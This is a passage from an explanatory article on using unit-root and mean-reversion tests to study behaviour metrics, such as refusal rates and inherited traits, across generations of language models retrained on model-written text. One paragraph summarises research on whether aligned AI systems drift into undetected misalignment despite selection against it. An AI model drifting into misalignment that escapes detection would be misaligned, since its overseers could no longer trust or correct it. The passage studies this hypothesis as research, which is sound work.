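# Unit-root and mean-reversion tests on behaviour measured across model generations

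## Behaviour series with one measurement per model generation

Unit-root tests and mean-reversion tests are statistical procedures for judging whether a quantity that fluctuates over time wanders with no level of its own or tends to return to one. Econometricians use them on exchange rates, prices and national output, for which a series can have hundreds of observations. The same question arises in artificial intelligence when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. If an evaluator measures a behaviour of every model in such a chain, such as how often it refuses borderline requests, the scores form a time series with one measurement per model.

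A *generation* is one round of producing data with a model and training the next model on it, and it is the unit of time for these series. A *lineage* is a chain of successive generations that starts from a single model. The *behaviour metric* is the number the evaluator records at each generation. It may come from a simple count, as a refusal rate does, or it may be the score that a second model, acting as judge, gives for a trait such as flattery. The *run length*, T, is the number of generations in the series.

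### How such a series arises

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through three lineages of models. The researchers made generation zero by fine-tuning a copy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (training it further on a small, chosen set of examples) on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named the owl. They then had it continue random number sequences 30,000 times and filtered out every answer that contained anything besides digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the remaining numbers to make generation one, which produced the numbers for generation two, and so on to generation ten. At each generation, they asked the model the same 20 questions about animals three times each and counted how many of the 60 answers mentioned an owl.

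The generation-zero models named the owl every time. Pooled over the three lineages, the share fell to 55.6 per cent at generation one and 21.1 per cent by generation ten. The untreated Qwen never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, so some of the trait remained after ten rounds of training on numbers alone.

This experiment shares several features with nearly every series of its kind. Only generation zero trained on text about owls, so the step from generation zero to generation one differs from the later steps, and a series with a single rule throughout starts at generation one. Each reading is also only a sample. One lineage ended with 12 owls in 60 answers, or 20 per cent, and Vo and colleagues give an interval of about 7 to 35 per cent around that figure. The score depends on both the test conditions and the model. When the researchers removed the default system prompt (the standing instruction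 placed before a conversation), the same generation-ten models mentioned no owls. Readings from different generations are comparable only if the evaluator keeps the questions, the sampling settings and the judge the same.

The training loop needs the same care. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) twice trained a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on its own text for three generations. The two runs differed only in the line of code that set the random seed, which determines the random draws used to pick each word. The share of distinct four-word sequences in the text fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when every generation used the same seed, but ended at 0.95 when each generation used a new one. The sampling software had given every request in a batch identical draws. Words that these draws happened to favour in one generation entered the training data, and the same draws favoured them again in the next,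 making them even more common.

The standard tests assume that each generation's chance disturbance is new, but a replayed seed delivers the same disturbance every time. An analyst who did not know about the replayed seed could mistake the resulting slide for a general property of model behaviour. Liu and Han also found that different models receive identical draws from the same seed, so two lineages that share a seed are not independent replications. Giving each request its own seed fixes both problems.

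### Three kinds of lineage

What passes from one generation to the next depends on where training starts. M₀ is the starting model, Mₜ is the model at generation t, Dₜ is the data that Mₜ₋₁ produced, and A is the training procedure.

In a *restarted lineage* every generation begins again from the same base model:

Mₜ = A(M₀, Dₜ)

In some lineages, each generation is trained afresh from the same base model, so only the data pass from parent to child. The owl lineages had this form, as did the ten-generation chains in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), where the stated aim of restarting was to separate the damage done by the data from gradual drift in the model's parameters. There is some reason to expect a pull toward the base model's behaviour in these lineages, because its habits enter again at every generation. A result in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) hints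 at this pull. A pretrained model, fine-tuned afresh each time, departed from the predictions of a simple word-count model in the direction that a reserve of knowledge outside the chain would produce.

In a *continued lineage* each generation trains on from its predecessor's weights:

Mₜ = A(Mₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

In a series with one measurement per model generation, a change can persist in the parameters even if it leaves little trace in the text. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) uses this design. Because any further training changes a model, whoever wrote the data, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) runs a control lineage beside the main one, with the same starting model, training procedure and quantity of text, but with new human text at every generation. The gap between the two lineages is the effect of the model-written data.

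Test results can depend on whether each generation restarts training or continues from the previous generation's weights. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that training on preferences amplified traits reliably only when the weights carried over. A result about persistence in a restarted lineage therefore may not hold in a continued one, even with the same model and metric.

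A *release lineage* is the series of models that a company sells under one name. Most people care about this series most, but it fits the tests' assumptions worst. Between two releases, the developer may change the architecture, the size of the model, the mix of human and synthetic data, and all of the later training. Releases may be two months or a year apart. Developers also look at how the last release behaved and correct what they dislike, so part of any pull back towards a level comes from people and may stop when their priorities change. The rule linking the third release to the fourth may therefore differ from the rule linking the seventh to the eighth. A test can still produce a number from such a series, but the result is an average over several different processes.

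Some laboratory designs come closer to this messier case. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) drew each generation's base model at random from four small open models and trained it on a growing pool, adding new human and model-written posts every round. On a collection of Twitter posts, quality and diversity hardly changed when one sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. The losses grew with the synthetic share and levelled off at about one half. A steady supply of human text seems to limit these losses, and may be why a lineage looks stable.

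### Does the score wander, or does something pull it back?

Suppose a model refuses 60 per cent of a set of borderline requests, and each generation adds a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If every disturbance persists, the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of the number of generations, reaching 4 points after four generations, 10 after twenty-five and 20 after a hundred. It keeps growing until scores approach the limits of 0 or 100 per cent. If each generation instead loses, on average, a fifth of the score's distance from 60 per cent, the standard deviation is 3 points after four generations and 3.3 after twenty-five, and it stays at 3.3 from then on.

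In the first few generations, a score that reverts to a long-run level is hard to tell apart from one that wanders, but the difference greatly affects how long a safety evaluation stays useful. If the score reverts, an evaluator who has found its long-run level and the usual spread around it can say something useful about generation one hundred. If it wanders, an evaluation of generation five slowly goes out of date, and the only remedy is to measure again.

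Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, examine the hypothesis that an initially aligned system, one that behaves as its specification intends, will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting against misalignment with fixed and imperfect metrics. They compare alignment to a warm pot in a cold room, because both are special states that random change tends to destroy. But they note that undetected misalignment is a rather special state too, and conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents. In one of their simulations, with a population of 10,000 agents, alignment fell with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, because selection weeded out the agents that drifted fast. Under such a law, alignment falls as much between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 100 and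 200, so most of a short stretch late in the series would look like a plateau.

Real series are easy to misread by eye in other ways. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on biographies it had written itself, and measured the gap in how well it recognised men's and women's professions. Two continued lineages started with a gap score of 13.2. In one, where the model completed the openings of human biographies, the later scores were 15.8, 15.4, 15.9, 20.4 and 19.4. In the other, where it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, they were 16.4, 18.8, 15.6, 13.9 and 13.5.

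Six readings are too few to show that the gap drifted in one lineage and reverted in the other. In the latter, the gap may have closed because the model became worse at the task for everyone. Over the same five rounds, its accuracy at naming professions fell from 80 to 72 per cent, and its score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 42 to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

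Vo and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own data. They say that ten generations are too few to tell whether the owl trait decays to zero or settles at some positive floor. Both possibilities involve a pull towards a fixed level, so neither is wandering in the strict sense. For a second, internal measure of the trait, a slow curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the next three almost exactly. If that curve continued, the measure would still be at 45 per cent of its original value at generation one hundred. Over ten generations, such a slow decline looks much the same as settling at a floor.

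### How long the published series are

Each additional measurement requires another round of data production and training, and published runs are short. Much longer chains take little compute only when no model is retrained, as in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), which passed texts from one unchanged model to the next.

| Study | Length | Metric |
|---|---|---|
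| Roe and colleagues | up to 20 fine-tuning cycles | judge model's score for a trait, 1 to 100 |
| Kovač and colleagues | 20 generations (0 to 19) | quality, diversity and political lean of texts |
| Liu | 11 generations (0 to 10) | frequency of 17 linguistic features |
| Vo and colleagues | 11 generations (0 to 10) | share of answers that mention an owl |
| *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* | 10 generations | coverage of rare words, fit to human text, variety of phrases |
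| Liu and Han | 3 to 8 generations | share of distinct four-word sequences |
| Proskurina and colleagues | 5 iterations | gender gaps and other bias scores |
| Perez and colleagues | 50 steps, no retraining | toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts |

Counting conventions differ. A series from generation 0 to generation 10 has eleven readings but only ten retrainings. None of these language models was retrained more than twenty times. *The Alignment Game* (2025) reports a loop of 100 iterations, but the model refitted each time was a Gaussian mixture, a simple statistical description of points in a plane.

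Researchers have more often run many chains than long ones. In one part of their study, Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 chains of 20 generations, using base models with under two billion parameters, and compared the last generation with the first. This comparison measures the net change in a chain but leaves out the intermediate generations, which a unit-root test needs.

### Null hypothesis, size and power

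A statistical test starts with a *null hypothesis*, a claim the analyst keeps unless the data would be too unlikely if it were true. Suppose two colleagues toss a coin every day to decide who buys coffee, and the one who keeps paying begins to suspect the coin is biased. Her null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. She decides to watch ten tosses and reject the null if nine or ten land on the same side.

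She can go wrong in two ways. A fair coin will produce a result that lopsided about 2 per cent of the time, and she will then accuse an honest colleague. The probability of rejecting the null when it is true is the *size* of the test, which analysts choose in advance, commonly at 5 per cent. The test may also miss a coin that really is biased. The *power* of the test is the probability that it rejects the null when the null is false, and it depends on how false the null is. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, her ten-toss test has a power of just under 5 per cent. She would miss the bias about nineteen times in twenty, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the coin is fair because the test did not reject the null.

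More tosses help, though slowly. With a hundred tosses, and a rule that rejects the null at 61 or more of either side, the size is about 3.5 per cent and the power against the same coin is still only 46 per cent. A thousand tosses make detection nearly certain. If the coin landed heads 95 per cent of the time, the original ten tosses would be enough to detect the bias about nine times in ten.

In a behaviour series, each generation corresponds to one toss. The null hypothesis of the most widely used test, the Dickey–Fuller test, is that the series wanders, so the test's power is the probability of detecting a pull towards a mean when there is one.

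## What random walk, mean reversion and attractor each mean

One equation covers both wandering and reversion, and one number in it decides between them. Let x(t) be the model's true score at generation t, and let μ be a fixed level. Then

x(t+1) = μ + ρ(x(t) − μ) + ε(t+1)

The next score equals μ plus a share ρ of the current score's deviation from μ, plus ε, a new random disturbance with mean zero and variance q. Econometricians call this a first-order autoregression because it predicts a series from its own last value. ρ is the *persistence coefficient* and ε is *process noise*. Process noise changes the model itself, so later generations inherit it, whereas measurement error affects only one reading.

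*Mean reversion* is the case where ρ is between 0 and 1. When ρ is exactly 1, μ cancels out and the equation becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + ε(t+1). This is a *random walk*, the simplest process with a *unit root*. Without μ, it has no level to return to. If ρ is above 1, deviations grow from one generation to the next.

### How fast a shock fades

Suppose one generation's training data happen to contain unusually many refusals, which push the refusal rate 10 points above μ. If ρ is 0.9, the expected deviation is 9 points a generation later, then 8.1, then 7.3. After k generations it is 10ρᵏ. The *half-life* h is the number of generations that halves the deviation, so it solves ρʰ = 0.5:

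h = ln 0.5 / ln ρ

The same shrinking limits how far lineages spread apart. Take many lineages with the same starting score. After t generations, each score contains the newest disturbance in full, the previous one multiplied by ρ, the one before that multiplied by ρ², and so on. The disturbances are independent, so their variances add up:

variance after t generations = q(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ²ᵗ⁻²) = q(1 − ρ²ᵗ)/(1 − ρ²)

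In a random walk, every term in the bracket equals 1, so the variance is qt and grows without limit. Under mean reversion, the variance levels off at q/(1 − ρ²). The table gives the spread as a standard deviation, in multiples of the standard deviation of one generation's noise.

| ρ | Half-life in generations | Share of a shock left after 10 generations | Spread after 10 generations | Long-run spread |
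|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 35% | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 60% | 2.57 | 3.20 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 82% | 2.90 | 5.03 |
| 1 | none | 100% | 3.16 | no limit |

After ten generations, lineages with ρ = 0.98 have spread almost as far as random walks. Their half-life is 34 generations, and none of the retrained language-model lineages described above ran that long.

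A process is *stationary* if its mean, its variance and the correlation between readings a given number of generations apart all stay the same over time. An *attractor* is a level of behaviour to which lineages return from different starting points. Both terms apply to the autoregression with ρ below 1, where μ is the attractor and the score fluctuates around μ in a stationary way once the effect of the starting point has faded. The same holds for the continuous-time version of the model, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In more complicated processes, one term can apply without the other.

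### Random walks and trends

A random walk can end up far from its start although nothing pushes it in any direction. A steady push is an extra term, δ, added at every generation:

x(t+1) = x(t) + δ + ε(t+1)

Econometricians call δ the "drift", but geneticists and many writers on machine learning use "drift" for random change with no direction, so "trend" is the safer word for δ.

A score can also revert to a trend line. In that case x(t) = a + δt + u(t), where a is the line's starting height and u, the deviation from the line, follows an autoregression with ρ below 1.

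If the refusal rate in the earlier example, with process noise of 2 points, also rises by an average of 1 point per generation, the random walk and mean reversion both predict a rise of 25 points after 25 generations. The trend doesn't change the spread around that prediction, which is 10 points for the random walk and 3.3 points for reversion with ρ = 0.8. If an accident in training adds 5 points, every later score in the random walk is 5 points higher than it would have been, while with reversion the score soon returns to near the trend line.

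Rejecting a unit root therefore does not show that the level is stable. A score that fell steadily along a straight line, with small fluctuations around it, would have no unit root and could still end at an alarming level. Conversely, the random walk in this example has no trend, but it ends more than 10 points from its start in about a third of lineages, and many of those series would look like trends. The first few generations of a reverting lineage that began far above its long-run level would also look like a trend, because all of its early movement is downwards.

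### Where a pull can come from

A toy training loop, simple enough to solve exactly, gives some idea of what determines the value of ρ. The "model" is a Gaussian distribution whose variance σ² stays fixed for now. At each generation, n numbers drawn from the current model become the training data, and their average becomes the mean of the next model.

The new mean is the average of n draws from a distribution centred on the old mean, so it equals the old mean plus a fresh sampling error with variance σ²/n. This makes the mean a random walk with q = σ²/n. Larger samples make the steps smaller, but ρ is still 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses this loop and shows that the chance of the final model being closer to the truth than the first one does not depend on n, because more data shrink the initial error and all the later steps in the same proportion. Increasing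 the sample size from one generation to the next raises that chance.

Now let a fraction α of each generation's data come fresh from the original source, whose mean is μ. The expected mean of the next model is αμ + (1 − α)x(t), so its expected deviation from μ is (1 − α) times the current one. Hence

ρ = 1 − α

With 10 per cent fresh data, ρ is 0.9 and the half-life is 6.6 generations. The half-life is 34 generations with 2 per cent fresh data and one generation with 50 per cent.

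He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, study a version in which the trainer can tell real from synthetic data and weight them separately. The new mean is w times the average of the real samples plus (1 − w) times the average of the synthetic ones, so ρ = 1 − w. The pull then depends on the weight and not directly on the number of real samples. Their formula for the long-run squared error of the mean has 2w − w² in its denominator, which equals 1 − ρ². It is the long-run variance of the autoregression, q/(1 − ρ²), derived differently.

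Their result also shows that the strongest pull does not give the smallest spread. Putting all the weight on the real samples makes ρ zero but loses the averaging that the synthetic samples provide. With equal numbers of real and synthetic samples, the best constant weight on the real ones is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. This weight cuts the long-run squared error by 38 per cent compared with using the real samples alone.

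The rule also holds beyond Gaussians. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that with a fresh share a, the expected value of any bounded, continuous score averaged over samples is a times its value in the source plus (1 − a) times its previous expected value. The refusal rate in a body of text is such an average. The proof assumes that each model fits its training data exactly, but a language model does not, and it adds habits of its own. On Wikipedia text, Kovač and colleagues found the largest losses of quality and diversity at intermediate shares of synthetic data, whereas the toy loop predicts that the pull towards the human data weakens steadily as the synthetic share grows. They suspect an interaction between the models' biases and the human text. For a real lineage, ρ = 1 − α is therefore best treated as a first guess.

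It also assumes that each generation discards the old data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, keep all the data in one pool and refit the Gaussian to the whole pool each time. If the newest batch makes up a share b of the pool and a fraction α of that batch is fresh, then ρ = 1 − αb, which rises towards 1 as the pool grows and b shrinks. With equal batches and 10 per cent fresh data, ρ passes 0.99 by the tenth addition, whereas it stays at 0.9 when old data are discarded.

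The mean still converges to the truth for any constant fresh share above zero, because the noise shrinks too, but convergence can be very slow. Halving the squared error eventually requires 32 times as much data in the pool if 10 per cent of each batch is fresh, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 1 per cent is. With no fresh data after the first round, the expected squared error does not vanish, but it never exceeds twice its initial value. An accumulating lineage therefore has no single persistence coefficient. Kovač and colleagues trained their models on samples from a growing pool, so a single ρ estimated from such a series would average over a pull that weakens with time.

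#### Old data and fresh data

Keeping some of the old text does not stabilise a lineage in the way that adding new human text does. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows why. In his simplest model, each generation keeps a random selection of the words in a corpus and replaces the rest with words drawn at random according to their current frequencies. If a rare word makes up 1 per cent of the corpus, it will make up about 1 per cent of both the kept part and the new part. Its expected frequency in the next generation is therefore 1 per cent, whatever share of the corpus is kept. If chance raises the frequency to 1.5 per cent, the expected next value is 1.5 per cent.

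Here ρ is again 1, and keeping more of the old text only makes the steps smaller. Replacing a quarter of the corpus at each generation reduces the variance of a step to about 44 per cent of what it is when the whole corpus is replaced. In both cases, a word that fills k of the M places in the corpus eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M, and otherwise ends up filling all M places.

The kept text doesn't pull the score back because it changes along with the lineage. Each generation inherits it with the chance changes of all earlier generations already in it. Fresh human data do pull the score back because their source doesn't change. If a lineage's "human" data came from a web full of its own earlier output, that pull would gradually weaken and disappear.

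#### Reversion to a prior

A chain can also revert without receiving any outside data. *Bayesian iterated learning* is a model of how languages and beliefs pass from one learner to the next. Each learner starts with a *prior*, which is how likely it judges each hypothesis to be before seeing any data. The learner updates its prior on data from the previous learner, picks a hypothesis, and produces data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, showed that if every learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its updated probability, the chain eventually visits each hypothesis as often as the prior alone would predict, whatever data started it.

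Suppose each learner estimates how often some behaviour occurs, using 90 observations from the previous learner and a shared prior. The prior is centred on 30 per cent and carries as much weight as 10 observations. The expected new estimate is then nine tenths of the previous learner's rate plus one tenth of 30 per cent, so ρ is 0.9 and the half-life is again 6.6 generations. The prior has the same effect on ρ as 10 per cent fresh data, but the chain reverts to the learners' own bias instead of the rate in the source. It does so whatever rate the original data had.

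Small details of the learning rule can determine whether there is a pull. A flat prior, for example, treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely and carries the weight of two observations. If learners with this prior pick rates at random as above, and each receives 100 observations, ρ is 100/102 and the chain reverts to 50 per cent with a half-life of 35 generations. If they choose the most probable rate instead, they copy the frequency they observed, so the prior has no effect and ρ is 1.

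Restarted lineages clearly resemble these chains, with the base model as the prior. But Perez and colleagues are wary of assuming that language models have priors in the way people do. They define an attractor as the fixed point of a rule linking a chain's final score to its initial one, without reference to learning. This is sensible because it describes reversion without assuming what causes it. Their method for finding the fixed point has problems when there is more than one.

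### Four hard cases

#### A loop that freezes at a random place

The toy loop can re-estimate its variance as well as its mean, with no fresh data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) plotted 25 runs of this version in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. Each run started with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and used 100 samples per generation. In every run the standard deviation went to zero, while the means settled at different values.

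The variance shrinks to zero even though its estimator is unbiased. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves only 75% of the original. These losses compound over many generations. The model's variance also determines the noise in the next generation's mean, so the mean stops moving once the variance is gone.

Suresh and colleagues found the same pattern for a yes-or-no behaviour that starts at 20 per cent. Every run ends at 0 or 100 per cent and stays there, and four runs in five end at 0. Borkar proves more generally that, without fresh data, the model ends up producing only one output, chosen by chance. His argument implies that each output's chance of being the final one equals its probability in the distribution that started the loop.

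A single run looks settled only because q falls to zero and the score stops wandering. The expected next score equals the current score at every step, so ρ is 1 throughout. The series is not stationary while the noise is shrinking, and once frozen it is stationary only in the trivial sense that a constant is. "Attractor" does not apply, because even runs with the same start stop at different scores, as comparing several lineages quickly shows.

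The Gaussian loop takes roughly n generations to freeze, where n is the sample size. For a training set of thousands of texts, that is far longer than any experiment. Rare behaviours disappear much sooner. In the word-frequency version of the model, an item that occurs λ times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k) of still being present after k generations. For an item that occurs five times, this guarantees only a 39 per cent chance of surviving ten generations.

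#### Two basins with rare jumps

A lineage might hold steady at a refusal rate near 20 per cent or near 80 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance in each generation of jumping to the other. About four in five twenty-generation series would contain no jump. They would show quick reversion to one level, and the analyst would have no reason to suspect the other. Over thousands of generations, the lineage would spend half its time near each level, and its average would be 50 per cent. Its expected deviation from that average would shrink by 2 per cent per generation, which is a persistence coefficient of 0.98 and a half-life of 34 generations. The same process can therefore yield a fast or a very slow estimate of reversion, depending on the length of the series.

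This process is stationary in the long run, and its distribution has two peaks. Each basin is an attractor for lineages that start near it, until a jump occurs. The score reverts on average to the overall mean of 50 per cent, but that mean is not an attractor because no lineage stays there.

Perez and colleagues found something similar with unchanged models. When Llama 3 models passed texts along a chain, the positivity scores gathered around two values. To locate attractors, they fit a straight line to the final scores against the initial ones. If the line has slope s and intercept I, they place the attractor at I/(1 − s) and give it a strength of 1 − s. This works well for an ordinary autoregression. After 50 steps the slope is ρ⁵⁰, so a ρ of 0.98 gives a strength of about 0.64.

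A fitted line gives a single attractor even when there are two basins. Suppose four chains start at 10, 30, 70 and 90 and end at 20, 20, 80 and 80. The fitted slope is 0.9, and the estimated attractor is at 50 with a strength of 0.1. There is no attractor at 50, and the estimate omits the two strong ones at 20 and 80. A plot of the final scores would show the two clusters immediately.

Fresh data do not rule out such cases. Borkar notes that his theorem fixes only the average of the long-run behaviour, which several different long-run regimes could share.

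#### Free movement inside a band

Suppose developers accept any refusal rate between 40 and 80 per cent and step in only when a model leaves that range. Within the range, nothing pulls the rate towards a particular value, and it moves as a random walk. When it leaves the range, developers push it back. Economists use similar models for the price of the same good in two cities, where a gap can persist until it exceeds the cost of transport.

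With noise of 2 points per generation, a lineage that starts at 60 per cent takes about 100 generations on average to reach an edge. Any shorter series is likely to be a plain random walk, so a test that failed to reject a unit root would describe it reasonably well. But in the long run the process is stationary. The score visits all parts of the band about equally often, and its variance stops growing.

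The attractor here is the band as a whole, not any particular level inside it, since lineages that start outside the band move into it. This may be enough for a safety evaluation if every rate in the band is acceptable. But a half-life would mean little, because the strength of the pull depends on the current score.

The outcome of a random walk depends on what happens at the edges of its range. In Riis's model the edges are absorbing, so a word whose frequency reaches zero is lost permanently.

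#### A score that reverts while other behaviour moves

A developer who measures the refusal rate and corrects it after every generation may keep it close to 60 per cent indefinitely, while the models' stated reasons for refusing, or the topics they refuse to discuss, could follow a random walk. The refusal rate would then be stationary, with 60 per cent as its attractor, but the models' behaviour as a whole would not be stationary or have an attractor.

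In the loop of He and colleagues, the error of the mean stays finite for any positive weight on real data, but the error of the covariance, which describes how the data spread around the mean, stays finite only above a minimum weight. With 10 synthetic samples per generation, that minimum is about 9.5 per cent. At a weight of 5 per cent, the mean reverts with a half-life of 13.5 generations and a finite long-run spread, while the expected squared error of the covariance grows without limit. An evaluator who recorded only the mean would see a mean-reverting series and miss the growing error. The minimum falls to about 1 per cent with 100 synthetic samples, so this problem is greatest in this toy model when the samples are small.

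Different scores can behave differently in language-model chains too. When Perez and colleagues asked models to rephrase texts repeatedly, toxicity scores quickly converged to a narrow peak near zero, but the spread of positivity scores changed little. A strong attractor for one metric is therefore weak evidence about how other metrics behave, even when all are measured on the same texts.

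## The Dickey–Fuller test

The statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed this test in the 1970s. It is based on the idea that a score pulled back towards some level should tend to fall when it is above that level and rise when it is below. In a random walk, the current score doesn't help predict the direction of the next change.

### The regression

Subtracting the previous score from both sides of the autoregression turns it into an equation for the change, Δx(t) = x(t) − x(t−1):

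Δx(t) = a + b·x(t−1) + ε(t), with b = ρ − 1 and a = (1 − ρ)μ

If a refusal rate has a long-run level of 60 per cent and ρ = 0.8, then b is −0.2 and a is 12. After a generation that refuses 70 per cent of requests, the expected change is 12 − 14 = −2 points. After one that refuses 50 per cent, it is +2 points. With a unit root, b is zero and the expected change is the same after any refusal rate.

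To run the test, an analyst pairs each change with the score before it, so eleven readings give ten pairs. She fits a straight line to the pairs by least squares, with intercept a and slope b, and divides b by its standard error to get the *t-ratio*. The null hypothesis is b = 0 and the alternative is b < 0, so only a strongly negative t-ratio is evidence against a unit root. She can also use the line to estimate the long-run level, −a/b, which is the score at which the expected change is zero.

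A random walk without a trend has a = 0 as well as b = 0. *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root* (Dickey and Fuller, 1981) therefore also gives a joint test of both conditions. But a trend alone can cause the joint hypothesis to be rejected, so the t-ratio on b remains the usual test for reversion.

### Why Student's distribution does not apply

In an ordinary regression with normal errors, the t-ratio follows Student's t distribution when the true slope is zero. With 25 pairs, an analyst would reject a zero slope at the 5 per cent level if the ratio fell below −1.71. This threshold is badly wrong for a random walk, because x(t−1) is the sum of all the earlier disturbances.

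The simplest version of the test, with no constant and a start at zero, shows the problem. The sign of the estimated slope is the sign of the sum of x(t−1)ε(t) over all generations. Squaring both sides of x(t) = x(t−1) + ε(t) and adding up over T generations gives

Σ x(t−1)ε(t) = ½[x(T)² − Σ ε(t)²]

Both terms in the bracket average qT, where q is the variance of one disturbance, so the sum is zero on average. In a long series, the sum of squared disturbances stays close to qT, but x(T)² is the square of one normally distributed number and falls below its average 68 per cent of the time. The estimated slope is therefore negative in about 68 per cent of random walks, although the true slope is zero.

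Fitting a constant makes the bias much worse. The regression then measures each score from the average of the series. Any finite series spends time both above and below its own average, and whenever it crosses that average it appears to be reverting. With a constant, about 96 per cent of long random walks give a negative slope, and the median t-ratio is about −1.6.

More data do not cure this. In a stationary series, the average squared deviation of the scores settles down as the series grows, and the t-ratio approaches a normal distribution. A random walk's average squared deviation keeps growing and depends on the path that the walk happened to take. Haldrup and Jansson (2005), in *Improving Size and Power in Unit Root Testing*, give the limit of the t-ratio for the version without a constant:

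t → ∫W dW / √(∫W² dr)

W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a random walk, and the integrals run over the whole series, rescaled to length one. In the version with a constant, W minus its average replaces W. The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both random and depend on the same path, so its distribution is not normal. An analyst who used the normal threshold of −1.645 for the t-ratio from a regression with a constant would reject a true unit root about 46 per cent of the time.

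### The critical values

No simple formula gives the right thresholds, so econometricians find them by simulation. They generate a great many random walks, run the regression on each, and record the value that only 5 per cent of the t-ratios fall below. The most widely used results come from James MacKinnon, an econometrician at Queen's University in Canada. In the 2010 edition of his paper, MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, ran 500 simulations of 200,000 series at each of 30 lengths. He then fitted a curve through the results, from which anyone can calculate a threshold by hand. For the 5 per cent test with a constant and n pairs, the curve is

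−2.86154 − 2.8903/n − 4.234/n² − 40.040/n³

| Pairs in the regression (n) | 5% critical value with a constant | 5% critical value with a constant and a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (extrapolated) | −3.29 | −4.07 |
| 10 (extrapolated) | −3.23 | −3.99 |
| 20 | −3.02 | −3.66 |
| 25 | −2.99 | −3.60 |
| 50 | −2.92 | −3.50 |
| 100 | −2.89 | −3.46 |
| No limit | −2.86 | −3.41 |

Textbooks often print critical values of −3.00 for 25 observations and −2.93 for 50, from the table in Fuller's 1976 book. The difference is too small to matter. A second paper, MacKinnon's *Numerical Distribution Functions For Unit Root And Cointegration Tests*, came with a free program that also calculates P values. A P value here is the probability, under the null, of a t-ratio at least as negative as the one observed.

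The shortest series in these simulations had 20 pairs, and most published lineages of retrained language models are shorter than that. For nine or ten pairs, the curve is an extrapolation, though it may still be a good one. The coefficients in the original 1990 edition, which came from separate and much smaller simulations, give −3.27 for nine pairs, close to the −3.29 from the newer coefficients.

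The assumption of normal disturbances is a greater worry. The shape of their distribution hardly matters in a long series, where many disturbances add up, but one unusually large disturbance can dominate the regression in a series of ten. An analyst with a short lineage can use a laptop to simulate random walks of the same length, with disturbances that resemble those of the metric, and take the test's threshold from the results.

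In *Exact Similar Tests for the Root of a First-Order Autoregressive Regression Model*, Kiviet and Phillips (1993) test short series without simulation. They add redundant terms to the regression so that, under the null, the estimated coefficient has the same distribution whatever the starting score or the trend. They can then calculate its critical values numerically to any accuracy. Their method still requires normal, independent disturbances, and they had not yet examined its power.

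### A constant or a trend

An analyst can run the regression with no constant or trend, with a constant only, or with both. The choice determines the alternative hypothesis to the unit root.

Leaving out the constant forces the long-run level to be zero. This could suit a trait that should die out completely, but not a refusal rate that reverts to 60 per cent. The published thresholds for this version of the test also assume that the series starts at zero. MacKinnon advises against this version because its assumptions are so unrealistic.

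When the regression includes a constant, the alternative hypothesis is that the series reverts to a fixed level, which is the natural choice for most behaviour metrics. But the critical values in the middle column are correct only if the random walk under the null has no trend. If it has one, the trend dominates the random movement as the series gets longer, and the distribution of the t-ratio approaches a normal distribution. In a short series, the distribution can lie anywhere between the Dickey–Fuller and the normal.

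Adding a trend term solves this problem:

Δx(t) = a + d·t + b·x(t−1) + ε(t)

With a trend term in the regression, the t-ratio on b has the same distribution whatever the steady trend in the random walk, and the alternative becomes reversion to a sloping line. The extra term makes it easier to fit a random walk as though it were reverting, so the 5 per cent threshold moves from −2.86 to −3.41 in long series. This makes reversion to a fixed level harder to detect. But if a score fluctuates closely around a rising line, a regression with only a constant will usually fail to reject the unit root, because the score keeps reaching new heights without falling back.

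A bounded score such as a refusal rate can't follow a sloping line forever, which is an argument for including a constant but no trend in the regression. Over ten or twenty generations, though, the score may well behave as if it had a trend. The analyst has to decide which alternative makes sense for the training procedure before looking at the scores, because a plot of a short series seldom shows which one is right.

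### Added lags

The basic test assumes that disturbances are independent across generations. Training could easily break this assumption. If a change in the data takes two generations to have its full effect, one upward step will tend to follow another. Haldrup and Jansson show that the limiting distribution of the t-ratio then depends on how the disturbances are correlated, so the standard critical values no longer apply.

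The *augmented Dickey–Fuller test* adds recent changes to the regression to absorb this correlation. Mikusheva (2007), in her lecture notes *Time Series Analysis*, shows where these terms come from. Suppose that a score depends on the last two scores rather than only the last one:

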